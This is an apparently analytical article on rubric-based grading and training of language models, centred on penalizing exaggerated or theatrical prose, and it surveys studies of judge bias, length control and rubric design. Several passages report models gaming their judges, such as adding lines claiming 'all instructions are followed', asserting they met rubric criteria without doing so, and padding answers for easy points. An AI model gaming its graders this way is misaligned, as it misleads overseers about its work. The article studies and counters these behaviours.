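#### Caps on the whole score

Human annotators for HoWToBench used a related rule when they graded passages that models wrote to fill gaps in a text. They scored each passage from 1 to 5, with the human original set at 4. Any error of consistency, accuracy or fluency kept the score below 3, however good the prose was, and the annotators had to pick the type of error from a menu. Because the reason is recorded, such a cap is easier to check than an unexplained low score.

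The list does not include exaggeration. The closest item is inconsistent style or tone, which would cover a theatrical paragraph in a sober report but not a speech that is theatrical throughout.

*RAVEL* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing models that plan, draft and revise their own texts, uses the same cap for human annotators, but its prompts for model judges have no such limit on style. When a model expands an outline, the judge compares the result's "vividness and rhetorical richness" with a human text's and gives the highest marks to "infectious prose". When a model revises a draft, the judge is told to look for raw emotion in place of "safe" observations. A rewrite such as the popping cork might score well, because the judge's instructions don't describe what too much vividness or emotion would look like.

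### Checking the facts separately

The sentence "The new bus lane has halved the morning trip" would pass any limit on vividness, because its tone is restrained. To catch it, a grader has to compare it with the source. A separate check also stops a lively style from making up for lost facts:

final score = style score if accuracy is at least F, and 0 otherwise

F is the lowest acceptable accuracy. In the public-speaking benchmark, F could be the share of questions that the answering model got right from a plain paraphrase. None of the twelve sets of speeches reaches that accuracy at 800 tokens, and only Llama-3-70B's speeches with the enhanced prompt reach it at the other two lengths.

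That limit may be too strict for talks, because good speakers leave things out on purpose. The transport office could instead list the facts a talk must include, in this case the two journey times and that they are averages. The check would then no longer count missing lesser details.

Questions about the source work well for finding facts the speech left out, but poorly for finding claims it invented. The source doesn't say the bus lane gave the city its life back, so nobody would write a question about that. The claims in the speech therefore have to be checked too. A judge can list them and look for support for each one in the source.

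Checking claims one by one is better than asking whether two texts mean the same thing. Sun and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the general question and found the results unsatisfactory. The models identified unrelated texts, but they judged two texts consistent when one was only part of the other. Newer models may do better, but a general question is still a weaker prompt to check for a missing figure.

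### Amplification relative to the source

A report on an earthquake may be vivid before anyone rewrites it, and a fixed limit on vividness would then penalise a speech for keeping the tone of its source. The alternative is to measure how much the rewrite adds:

penalty = k × (rewrite's strength − source's strength − a), or 0 if this is negative

The allowance, a, is how much stronger the style may become without a penalty. It might be 14 points on the benchmark's scale, roughly the gap between the average TED talk and the average source text. An earthquake report that goes from 50 to 60 would not be penalized, although 60 is more vivid than the average political speech. Yet a dry notice that goes from 20 to only 45, close to the average for TED talks, would exceed the allowance by 11 points.

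The second result looks wrong, since dry texts most need livelier wording. For vividness, a range set by human speeches is usually a better standard than a comparison with the source. Comparing with the source suits qualities a rewrite should preserve, such as how serious, certain or upsetting something is.

A scale of this kind comes from research on emotional support. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, examined almost 9,000 replies by GPT-5.6 to Reddit posts in which people vented or asked for advice. One of the nine behaviours they measured was emotional amplification, which means that a reply is more intense than the person's own message. Model judges first decided whether a reply raised the emotional temperature or prolonged the focus on distressing matters. If it did, they rated it from 1 to 4:

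| Level | What the reply does | Example from the guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Matches the person's intensity or stays slightly below it | "That sounds frustrating." |
| 2 | Uses a stronger emotion word than the person did | "That must have been incredibly hurtful and unfair." |
| 3 | Presents the event as an injustice or catastrophe before the person does | "That's outrageous. No one deserves to be treated that way." |
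| 4 | Sounds more upset than the person who wrote in | "I am disgusted just hearing this!" |

Replies without the behaviour score 0. A penalty based on this scale should start at level 2, because a reply at level 1 dwells on the distress without intensifying anything.

Chi and colleagues separate the yes-or-no question from the rating because measures of agreement between raters become unstable when a behaviour is rare. The separation also shows whether a rater missed the amplification or noticed it and thought it mild. That would help anyone testing a judge of exaggeration, since better examples can address the first mistake and clearer rating levels the second.

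On this scale, calling the six minutes in the transport office's news "a big improvement" would be level 2, calling them "a triumph for the whole city" would be level 3, and saying "I could weep with joy" would be level 4. The score might allow level 2 for a speaker at a public meeting, but someone comforting a distressed person should usually stay below it.

### How can a grader detect exaggeration?

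Every formula so far needs a measurement of the text, but a vividness score measures only how strong the style is. Three detection methods look useful, and they catch different faults.

One way is to train a classifier to label each sentence as literal or hyperbolic. Developers can train it on pairs of sentences that make the same point, one literally and one with obvious overstatement. The classifier would probably flag "it's a rocket" but miss "halved", which is literal but false. It would also flag hyperbole that suits its subject, the kind Quintilian admired. The labels therefore shouldn't lower the score directly, but developers can use them to select sentences for a judge that is told the audience and the occasion.

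Another method is to compare the strength of claims with the source. The invented sentences in this table all overstate the news about the bus lane, each in a different respect:

| What becomes stronger | Overstated claim |
|---|---|
| Size | "The new lane has halved the morning trip." |
| Scope | "The new lane has made every bus in the city faster." |
| Certainty | "The new lane will save you six minutes every morning." |
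| Importance | "The new lane has given this city its life back." |

A program alone can check the size. The trip became 6/42, or about 14%, shorter. Halving it would be a 50% cut, so the claim overstates the change by a factor of 3.5. Checking scope and certainty requires a judge that can distinguish the average morning trip from everyone's trip. Importance is the hardest to check, because the source gives the figures and readers decide how much they matter. None of these comparisons would catch the popping cork example, because its figures are right.

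The remaining method is to train or prompt a judge with contrasting examples. Sun and colleagues' prompt for five increasingly vivid versions of a sentence is a useful starting point, but the versions also need a label showing which is best for a named audience.

Their prompts also show how easily such examples can vary in more than one respect. The vividness prompt calls for sentences that encourage "active participation and dialogue among the audience members", an instruction that also appears in the interactivity prompt, where it belongs. A scorer trained on the results may have learned to treat a question to the audience as vivid. The emotionality prompt comes closer to what a detector needs, because it has GPT-3.5 choose an emotion that fits the sentence before writing. But the five versions then become steadily more emotional, and no label marks where the emotion stops being appropriate.

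For the bus lane, a good set of examples would include the cup of coffee, the popping cork, the sober but false "halved" and the theatrical version with both faults. Each would have separate labels for excessive style and overstated facts. The set should also contain bold images that work, labelled acceptable, so that the detector doesn't treat every metaphor as a fault.

People have to provide at least some of these labels, and they may need training. In the study by Chi and colleagues, a majority of untrained raters spotted only 60% of the replies in which two clinically trained annotators had both found a group of behaviours that included amplification and agreement with the person's view of events. The figure for amplification alone could be different.

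A second model is a weak substitute for human judges. Feng and colleagues compared five model judges for HoWToBench. The models' scores correlated with one another at more than 0.5, but the scores from two of the models, GLM-4 and GPT-4o, correlated very poorly with those from human experts.

### Two sample rules

The following rules are illustrations, and nobody has tested them. The rule for vividness combines a limit on credit with a gate:

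> **Vividness, 0 to 10 points.** Give 5 points if a comparison, example or concrete detail helps this audience understand a fact from the source. Give 5 more if the text helps them picture why that fact matters to them. Further images earn nothing. If the wording makes the subject seem much bigger, more certain or more dramatic than the source and the occasion justify, give 0 for the whole item and quote the words responsible. Allow obvious hyperbole if it suits the subject and would not mislead this audience.

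At the public meeting, the cup of coffee would earn 10 points because it explains the saving and connects it with people's mornings. The flat version and the popping cork would each earn 0. If the talk were for schoolchildren, a judge could reasonably give the popping cork 10. The theatrical version and the flat one would tie at 0, so the separate fact check would have to rank the flat one higher.

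The rule for orality rewards ease of listening and uses human speech to limit fillers:

> **Orality, 0 to 10 points.** Give 5 points if a listener could follow every sentence on first hearing. Give 5 more if a speaker would naturally use these words with this audience. Fillers such as "you know" earn nothing. Deduct 3 points if fillers are more frequent than in 90% of human speeches of the same kind.

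A program should count the fillers, since it can do so easily and the judge can then focus on the other questions. The human speeches must come from transcripts that keep fillers, because compared with cleaned-up ones even a normal "well" would look excessive. The size of the deduction matters less here than it did for the exaggerated text with a comparison and an example, because fillers earn no points under this rule. Even a 1-point deduction would lower the score of a text with too many.

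## Do penalties work, and what can go wrong?

No published study appears to have penalized exaggerated wording and then compared the scores with readers' opinions. The closest evidence comes from attempts to correct other faults, such as model judges giving higher scores for formatting and trained models padding their answers. Some of these attempts use an explicit penalty, while others change the grading method without specifying a fault to penalize.

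### Correcting a judge's taste for formatting

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five model judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one in markdown with headings, bullet points and bold type. On a subset of 30 pairs, four judges chose markdown 73% to 97% of the time. GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time, close to the 57% for two human annotators. The human figure has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, and one of the annotators was Soumik.

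The main comparison covers four corrections, none of them an explicit penalty. The table averages results across the five judges. The ordinary pairs come from MT-Bench, a collection of answers that people have compared. The deceptive pairs come from LLMBar, and in each pair one answer is clearly better but the other has superficial appeal.

| Correction | Model calls per pair | Agreement with people, ordinary pairs (%) | Agreement with the correct verdict, deceptive pairs (%) |
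|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 63.5 | 75.5 |
| Judge both orders and call it a tie if the verdicts differ | 2 | 65.6 | 69.4 |
| Score five criteria | 1 | 64.5 | 74.1 |
| Reason step by step before deciding | 1 | 65.7 | 80.1 |
| All three together | 2 | 68.2 | 70.9 |

Step-by-step reasoning also reduced the preference for markdown the most. This preference, the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose, fell from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4. But reasoning also made GPT-4o, which had been neutral about length, tend to prefer longer answers.

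The three corrections together raised Claude's agreement with people on ordinary pairs from 58.0% to 69.5%, but its preference for markdown also rose slightly, to 0.73. A judge can agree with people more often overall and still keep a particular bias. Testing whether a correction reduces a bias toward theatrical wording therefore requires measuring that bias directly.

The expensive judges did not perform best. Gemini 2.5 Flash with all three corrections agreed with people 71.0% of the time and cost about a tenth of a cent per comparison. Claude with the same corrections cost about 15 times as much.

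These results may not carry over to speeches. The preference for markdown was weakest in creative writing, where GPT-4o favoured prose and Claude had no preference. Soumik also recommends standardizing the formatting before judging, which a program can do without changing the words, whereas removing exaggeration from a speech requires rewriting it.

### Length control and what came after it

An older correction adjusts for length. In 2024, Dubois and colleagues added it to AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a model judge compares two models' answers. They fitted a statistical model that predicts the judge's choice from several factors, including the difference in length, then used it to calculate what the judge would have chosen if the answers had been equally long.

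Arena-Hard, another benchmark, now also reports a win rate that controls for style, including formatting. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports win rates with and without controls for the models trained in the study, and the difference can be large. Training with rubrics from an earlier method, ChasingTail, raised a 7-billion-parameter model's win rate on AlpacaEval by 12.3 points, but by only 3.0 points with length control.

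The same method could control for vividness, but its simplest version, which sets the difference in vividness to zero, would remove all the credit a judge gives for vividness, including the credit the cup of coffee deserves. To separate useful vividness from excess, the statistical model would need human ratings and a curve that can bend downward.

Length control corrects a comparison after the judge has made it. Developers can instead deduct points for length during training, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* did so in every run that used a rubric as the reward. Answers longer than 4,096 tokens lost reward in proportion to the excess, up to 0.5 at 8,192 tokens. Trained answers still grew to about four times their original length. At roughly four characters per token, the average answer was about 2,900 tokens, too short to be penalized. A penalty that applies only to extreme exaggeration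 could likewise leave milder exaggeration unpenalized.

### Evidence from training

#### Criteria that compensate for one another

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* argues that the usual way of adding up rubric points is flawed because a model that misses the one piece of advice that matters can make up the lost points with easy extras nobody asked for. A model trained with this scoring, given only the message "My baby has a fever", wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both physician-written criteria for that case.

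The experiments compared ways of turning the same kind of checklist into a reward for training a 4-billion-parameter model on medical questions. Coverage measures how well answers meet detailed rubrics of the kind used in training. Appropriateness measures how well they meet criteria that physicians wrote and that were not used in training, such as whether an emergency referral is clear. A model judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored both. Each result for a trained model is an average of three runs.

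| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Sum of the criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Sum, with new weights, some of them negative | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Sum, with half the maximum length | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Groups of criteria that must all hold | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| One mark for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
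| ProRubric (rewritten groups with failure clauses) | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 | 10,600 |

Using the sum of the criteria scores as the reward cut appropriateness by more than half. When the judge read the whole checklist and gave one mark from 1 to 10, the model recovered almost 40% of the loss, about as much as with ProRubric, without anyone having to rewrite the criteria. Shorter answers hardly helped, so length alone doesn't explain the damage. Even the best reward in the table left appropriateness well below the original model's.

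The explicit penalties had little effect. In the row with new weights, criteria about needless tests had a weight of −1, but these made up only 2.6% of the criteria, and several other weights changed at the same time. ProRubric's failure clauses raised appropriateness by 2.3 points, about as much as results for the same reward varied from run to run.

Adding a single criterion, that an answer should address the question, stay in scope and suit the person who asked, had a larger effect. It raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2 with the ordinary sum and from 36.8 to 43.1 with ProRubric. This is probably the nearest equivalent to adding "suits the occasion" to a vividness rubric. The test overstates the benefit, though, because the added criterion overlaps almost entirely with what the physicians' criteria measure.

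The judge also applied this criterion badly. It failed 54.0% of the original model's answers, and a second model that reviewed a sample of those verdicts found 52.0% of the sampled verdicts unwarranted. The criterion seems to have worked mainly by discouraging added material. An inaccurate penalty can evidently still change a model in useful ways, but it will also penalize many good texts.

Models trained on writing tasks improved on a general measure of appropriateness, by 16.0 points with the ordinary sum and by 24.3 with ProRubric. Two model judges that saw no rubric also preferred the trained model's texts in nearly every pair with a clear winner. The study does not establish why. The appropriateness measure covers relevance, fit to the user, repetition and unsupported claims, but not theatrical wording, so the texts could have become more theatrical without losing points for it.

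#### Leaving out criteria at random

A model can learn a trick that satisfies the same criterion at every training step. To make such tricks less reliable, *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removed a random 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria at every step. It scored all 16 answers to a question on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stayed comparable.

Researchers trained models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical and science rubrics and tested dropout, which removes some of the rubric criteria during training. GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded answers to other questions during training. Without dropout, the stronger judge's scores rose and then fell while the training judge's kept rising. With half the criteria removed, the stronger judge's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model late in training averaged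 30.1% in medicine and 57.4% in science, compared with 28.2% and 50.4% without dropout. The peak scores were about the same, so dropout mostly slowed the later decline. Removing groups of similar criteria together helped a little more.

Most of these figures come from single runs. The one time the researchers ran ordinary dropout twice with the same settings, the results differed by 3.1 points, more than the gain in medicine.

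Dropout can't replace a penalty, because it can't add a criterion that the rubric lacks and, on average, it doesn't change the incentives. In the earlier ten-criterion rubric for the bus-lane speech, the exaggerated version led by 70 points to 60. Giving each criterion a 50% chance of removal would halve that lead to 5 points on average, but it would halve all other differences between texts too, and the training method rescales them anyway. The single criterion against exaggeration would also be missing half the time. Yang, Guo and colleagues suggest a possible extension in which certain criteria are never removed.

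#### Attacking a rubric before training

Yang, Zhang and colleagues look for gaps in a rubric before training starts. In their method, RubricArmor, one model writes a deliberately bad answer that meets every criterion in the rubric. If a second model confirms that the answer has a serious defect, a third revises the rubric. The revision stands only if the bad answer now scores lower and a reviewing model approves the change. The process repeats for up to seven rounds.

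Rubrics made this way picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time on average across nine sets of comparisons, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in a single step and 74.0% for those from the best competing method. When used to train three small models, RubricArmor's rubrics gave the best result on 13 of 15 measures. The method uses no negative points, since a bad answer fails one of the revised criteria.

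In one variant of the repair, the attacking model only described possible defects, without writing an answer that had them. Accuracy on a set of difficult chat comparisons fell to 69.1%, below the 74.7% for rubrics with no repair. Yang, Zhang and colleagues suspect that criteria against unconfirmed faults penalized valid answers. A developer who imagines what theatrical prose looks like and bans it could make the same mistake. It would be safer to start from an actual text that scores well but readers dislike, such as the popping cork example.

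#### Criteria against known tricks

The clearest explicit penalties target tricks that developers have already seen. *AdvancedIF* (2025) reports that a model being trained to follow instructions added lines such as "all instructions are followed" to mislead the judge. In response, *AdvancedIF* added two criteria to every rubric. An answer had to be free of odd additions, such as wordy self-evaluation, and it had to be complete, with no cut-off last sentence. The reward was 1 if an answer met every criterion and 0 if it failed any of them.

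*AdvancedIF* reports that the criteria solved the problem and that the tricks returned without them, but it supports this with examples and gives no count. Training with the all-or-nothing reward led to a score of 58.1%, compared with 53.6% for a reward with partial credit and 51.4% before training. However, the score counts only answers that meet every criterion, as the all-or-nothing reward does, so the comparison favours that reward.

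*CARE* (Li, Song et al., 2026) adds such criteria during training. At each step, a model judge compares the highest-scoring answer with a reference answer by GPT-4.1. If the judge decides that the answer got its score through a trick, it either rewrites the criterion or adds a new one against the trick, and any answer that breaks the new criterion gets a reward of 0. Models trained this way kept improving against the reference answers for 300 steps, while models trained with the other methods in the comparison did not. CARE also sharpens its ordinary criteria during training, so this comparison doesn't show how much the penalty contributed.

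*Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (2025) likewise used "defense" rubrics against tricks such as flattery when training a model called Rubicon. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) found that a released version of Rubicon beat its starting model on several open-ended benchmarks but did worse on two tests of following precise instructions. Neither result measures the effect of the defense rubrics alone.

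### Objections to penalizing exaggeration

#### Flat prose

A model can avoid every penalty for exaggeration by never writing anything lively. Suppose that a text already earns 5 points for an example and could earn 5 more for a good comparison, but that a verdict of "exaggerated" cancels all the points. If the judge wrongly gives that verdict to a fraction q of texts with good comparisons, adding one changes the average score from 5 to 10 × (1 − q), which is an improvement only if q is below 50%. In the medical experiments, the appropriateness criterion wrongly failed roughly 28% of the original model's answers. At that rate, adding the comparison would still raise the average score, but by about 2 points instead of 5.

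*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* included a penalty in some runs for moving away from the original model's behaviour. At its strongest, the penalty brought appropriateness back up to 49.3, but it also mostly prevented learning, since coverage was only 28.4, barely above the original model's 26.6.

The best protection is to keep rewarding good images and penalize only excessive ones. It also helps to tell the judge which stylistic choices are optional. *Writer-R1* (2026) gives each writing prompt its own rubric, which separates these choices from required properties. A rubric for a council speech could require both journey times and leave the comparison to the writer. Developers should still check whether images that readers liked become rarer after training.

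#### Hyperbole that suits the occasion

Comedy, children's stories and campaign speeches often depend on exaggeration, so a single limit for all genres would spoil them. Setting each genre's limit from human texts in that genre mostly avoids this problem. In the public-speaking benchmark, political speeches were more vivid than TED talks, so campaign speeches would get a higher limit.

A limit set for each genre still penalizes the unusual speech that goes further than earlier ones and succeeds. In genres where readers enjoy boldness, having a person review the speech would be better than deducting points automatically. But the factual check should apply in every genre.

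#### Dialect and ordinary hesitation

An orality penalty based on transcripts of lectures in standard English could treat dialect grammar as too informal. In one study, models already used features of African-American English less than human writers did, and such a penalty would reduce their use further. Simple counts of fillers also include words that are not fillers. In "she was like, no way", "like" introduces a quotation, but a program that counts "like" as a filler would penalize it.

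Developers can reduce these errors by comparing each text with speeches given on similar occasions by speakers of the same variety, and by counting only fillers, not grammar or pronunciation. Speakers of that variety should check which words count as fillers. Even then, an upper limit set at the 90th percentile of human speeches would penalize one in ten of them. That limit might be acceptable for a model's generic speech, but it would be wrong for a text meant to sound like a particular person who hesitates a lot.

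#### Lists of banned words

A list of banned words is easy to apply and explain. But a model that loses points for "galactic" can write "cosmic" instead and exaggerate the stakes just as much. The list will also penalize literal uses, such as "rocket" in a speech about a space launch.

A word list is more useful for monitoring than as part of the reward. If "galactic" suddenly appears in half of a model's stories, someone should read them and find out what the reward is encouraging. A criterion can then describe the fault itself, such as stakes far larger than the plot supports. Updating criteria during training, as Li and colleagues do, may also catch new exaggerations that replace the old ones, if the judge recognises them.

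#### A judge that admires the fault

The hardest objection to answer is that most of these methods rely on a model to detect the exaggeration. If the judge model rates photons whispering prayers as good writing, it won't apply the penalty. RubricArmor has the same weakness, since its rubric stays unchanged when the model that checks for defects finds none. Yang, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this model's errors can carry over into the revised rubric.

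Requiring a judge to quote evidence helps with some scoring errors. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a model whose answers increasingly included claims to have met the rubric but lacked the required explanation. Late in training, all eight answers got full marks on 41.2% of the questions, so the rubric could no longer distinguish between answers to those questions. The remedy was to make the judge quote the passage that met each criterion, and then to check the quotation. A judge of exaggeration could likewise have to quote the most dramatic phrase and the fact in the source that justifies it, though it might still approve an exaggerated phrase after quoting it.

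A stronger measure is to train the judge on human verdicts. In *AdvancedIF*, fine-tuning the judge on expert raters' labels raised its F1 score for agreement with them from 0.515 to 0.728. Those labels mostly concerned instructions with fairly clear answers, such as whether a header was bold. The improvement might be smaller for questions that are more a matter of opinion, such as whether a metaphor suits a public meeting.

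### Alternatives to a penalty

The simplest alternative is to ask a judge which text is better overall, without a rubric. This can reveal faults that a rubric leaves out, as Mahmoud and colleagues found with medical answers. But the result may depend heavily on the judge. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two model judges compared 300 pairs of science answers, each with one answer from before training and one from after. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained model's answer in 262 pairs and the original model's in 3. GPT-5.6-luna preferred the original model's answer in 151 pairs and the trained model's in 15. The trained model's answers were more complete but less focused, and the judges apparently weighed those qualities differently. An overall verdict on a theatrical speech could hide a similar disagreement.

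Another option is to compare each text with a human one, as the Chinese writing benchmark does. CARE does something similar with its reference answers, although GPT-4.1 wrote them. The comparison can also show that the new answer is better in some way, so the reference isn't an upper limit. But human speeches on the same subject are expensive to collect.

Expert edits would give more detail. An editor who cuts two of a speech's five metaphors shows which ones were excessive and what a better version looks like. Developers could train a model to prefer the edited version, or train a judge to predict the cuts. The editors' taste might differ from the audience's, as trained writers' taste differed from lay readers' in the experiments, so some of the audience should read the edited versions too.

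No one seems to have tested this method directly on exaggeration, and related results are mixed. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, training a model to imitate selected answers raised its appropriateness score from 54.1 to 66.3, but a larger model trained the same way lost 12 points on a difficult science test. In Li and colleagues' experiments, imitating the reference answers worked well for a model with no earlier instruction training, but an ordinary rubric worked better for a model that had received it. In both studies, models wrote the example answers.

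### A test that would isolate the penalty

A good test would change only the penalty. It could start with 40 source texts in each of four genres, such as lectures, council speeches, campaign speeches and children's stories. Writers would turn each source into five versions of increasing strength, with the same facts and roughly the same length. A separate set would vary only the fillers.

One judge would then score every text with three rubrics. The basic rubric would have no penalty, the second would add one, and the third would instead add an irrelevant criterion with the same weight. The third is needed because any extra criterion can change how a judge treats the others.

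People from the intended audience would rate the texts without knowing their scores or who wrote them. Each person would read only one version of a given source, say how much they liked and trusted it, and answer questions about its content. The main result would be the loss in approval, which is how much lower readers rate the version with the highest score than the version they like best.

An invented example shows why the results need separating by genre. Suppose approval follows the earlier peaked curve, but the best strength differs between genres. Without a penalty, the score is highest at strength 5 in every genre. With a penalty of 2 points for each level above 3, it is highest at strength 3 in every genre, including those where another strength is best.

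| Genre | Strength readers like best | Loss without the penalty | Loss with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lecture | 2 | 9 | 1 |
| Council speech | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Campaign speech | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Children's story | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Average | 3.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 |

The penalty makes the children's stories much worse and does not improve the campaign speeches, even though the average loss falls by more than half. Someone who saw only the average would conclude that the penalty worked.

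To estimate how often readers prefer one version to another, to within 5 percentage points, researchers would need about 385 independent judgments per genre, and more if the same people judge several texts. With Soumik's 60 judgments, the margin of error was about 13 points.

A penalty that works on prepared texts could still fail once a model's writing is optimized for the score. The next step would be to use each rubric to select the best of 64 new drafts, and then to train models with each rubric several times, because single runs can differ by several points. Readers would again rate the results blind. If the penalty had only taught the model to exaggerate in ways the judge doesn't detect, the scores would improve without any improvement in the readers' ratings.
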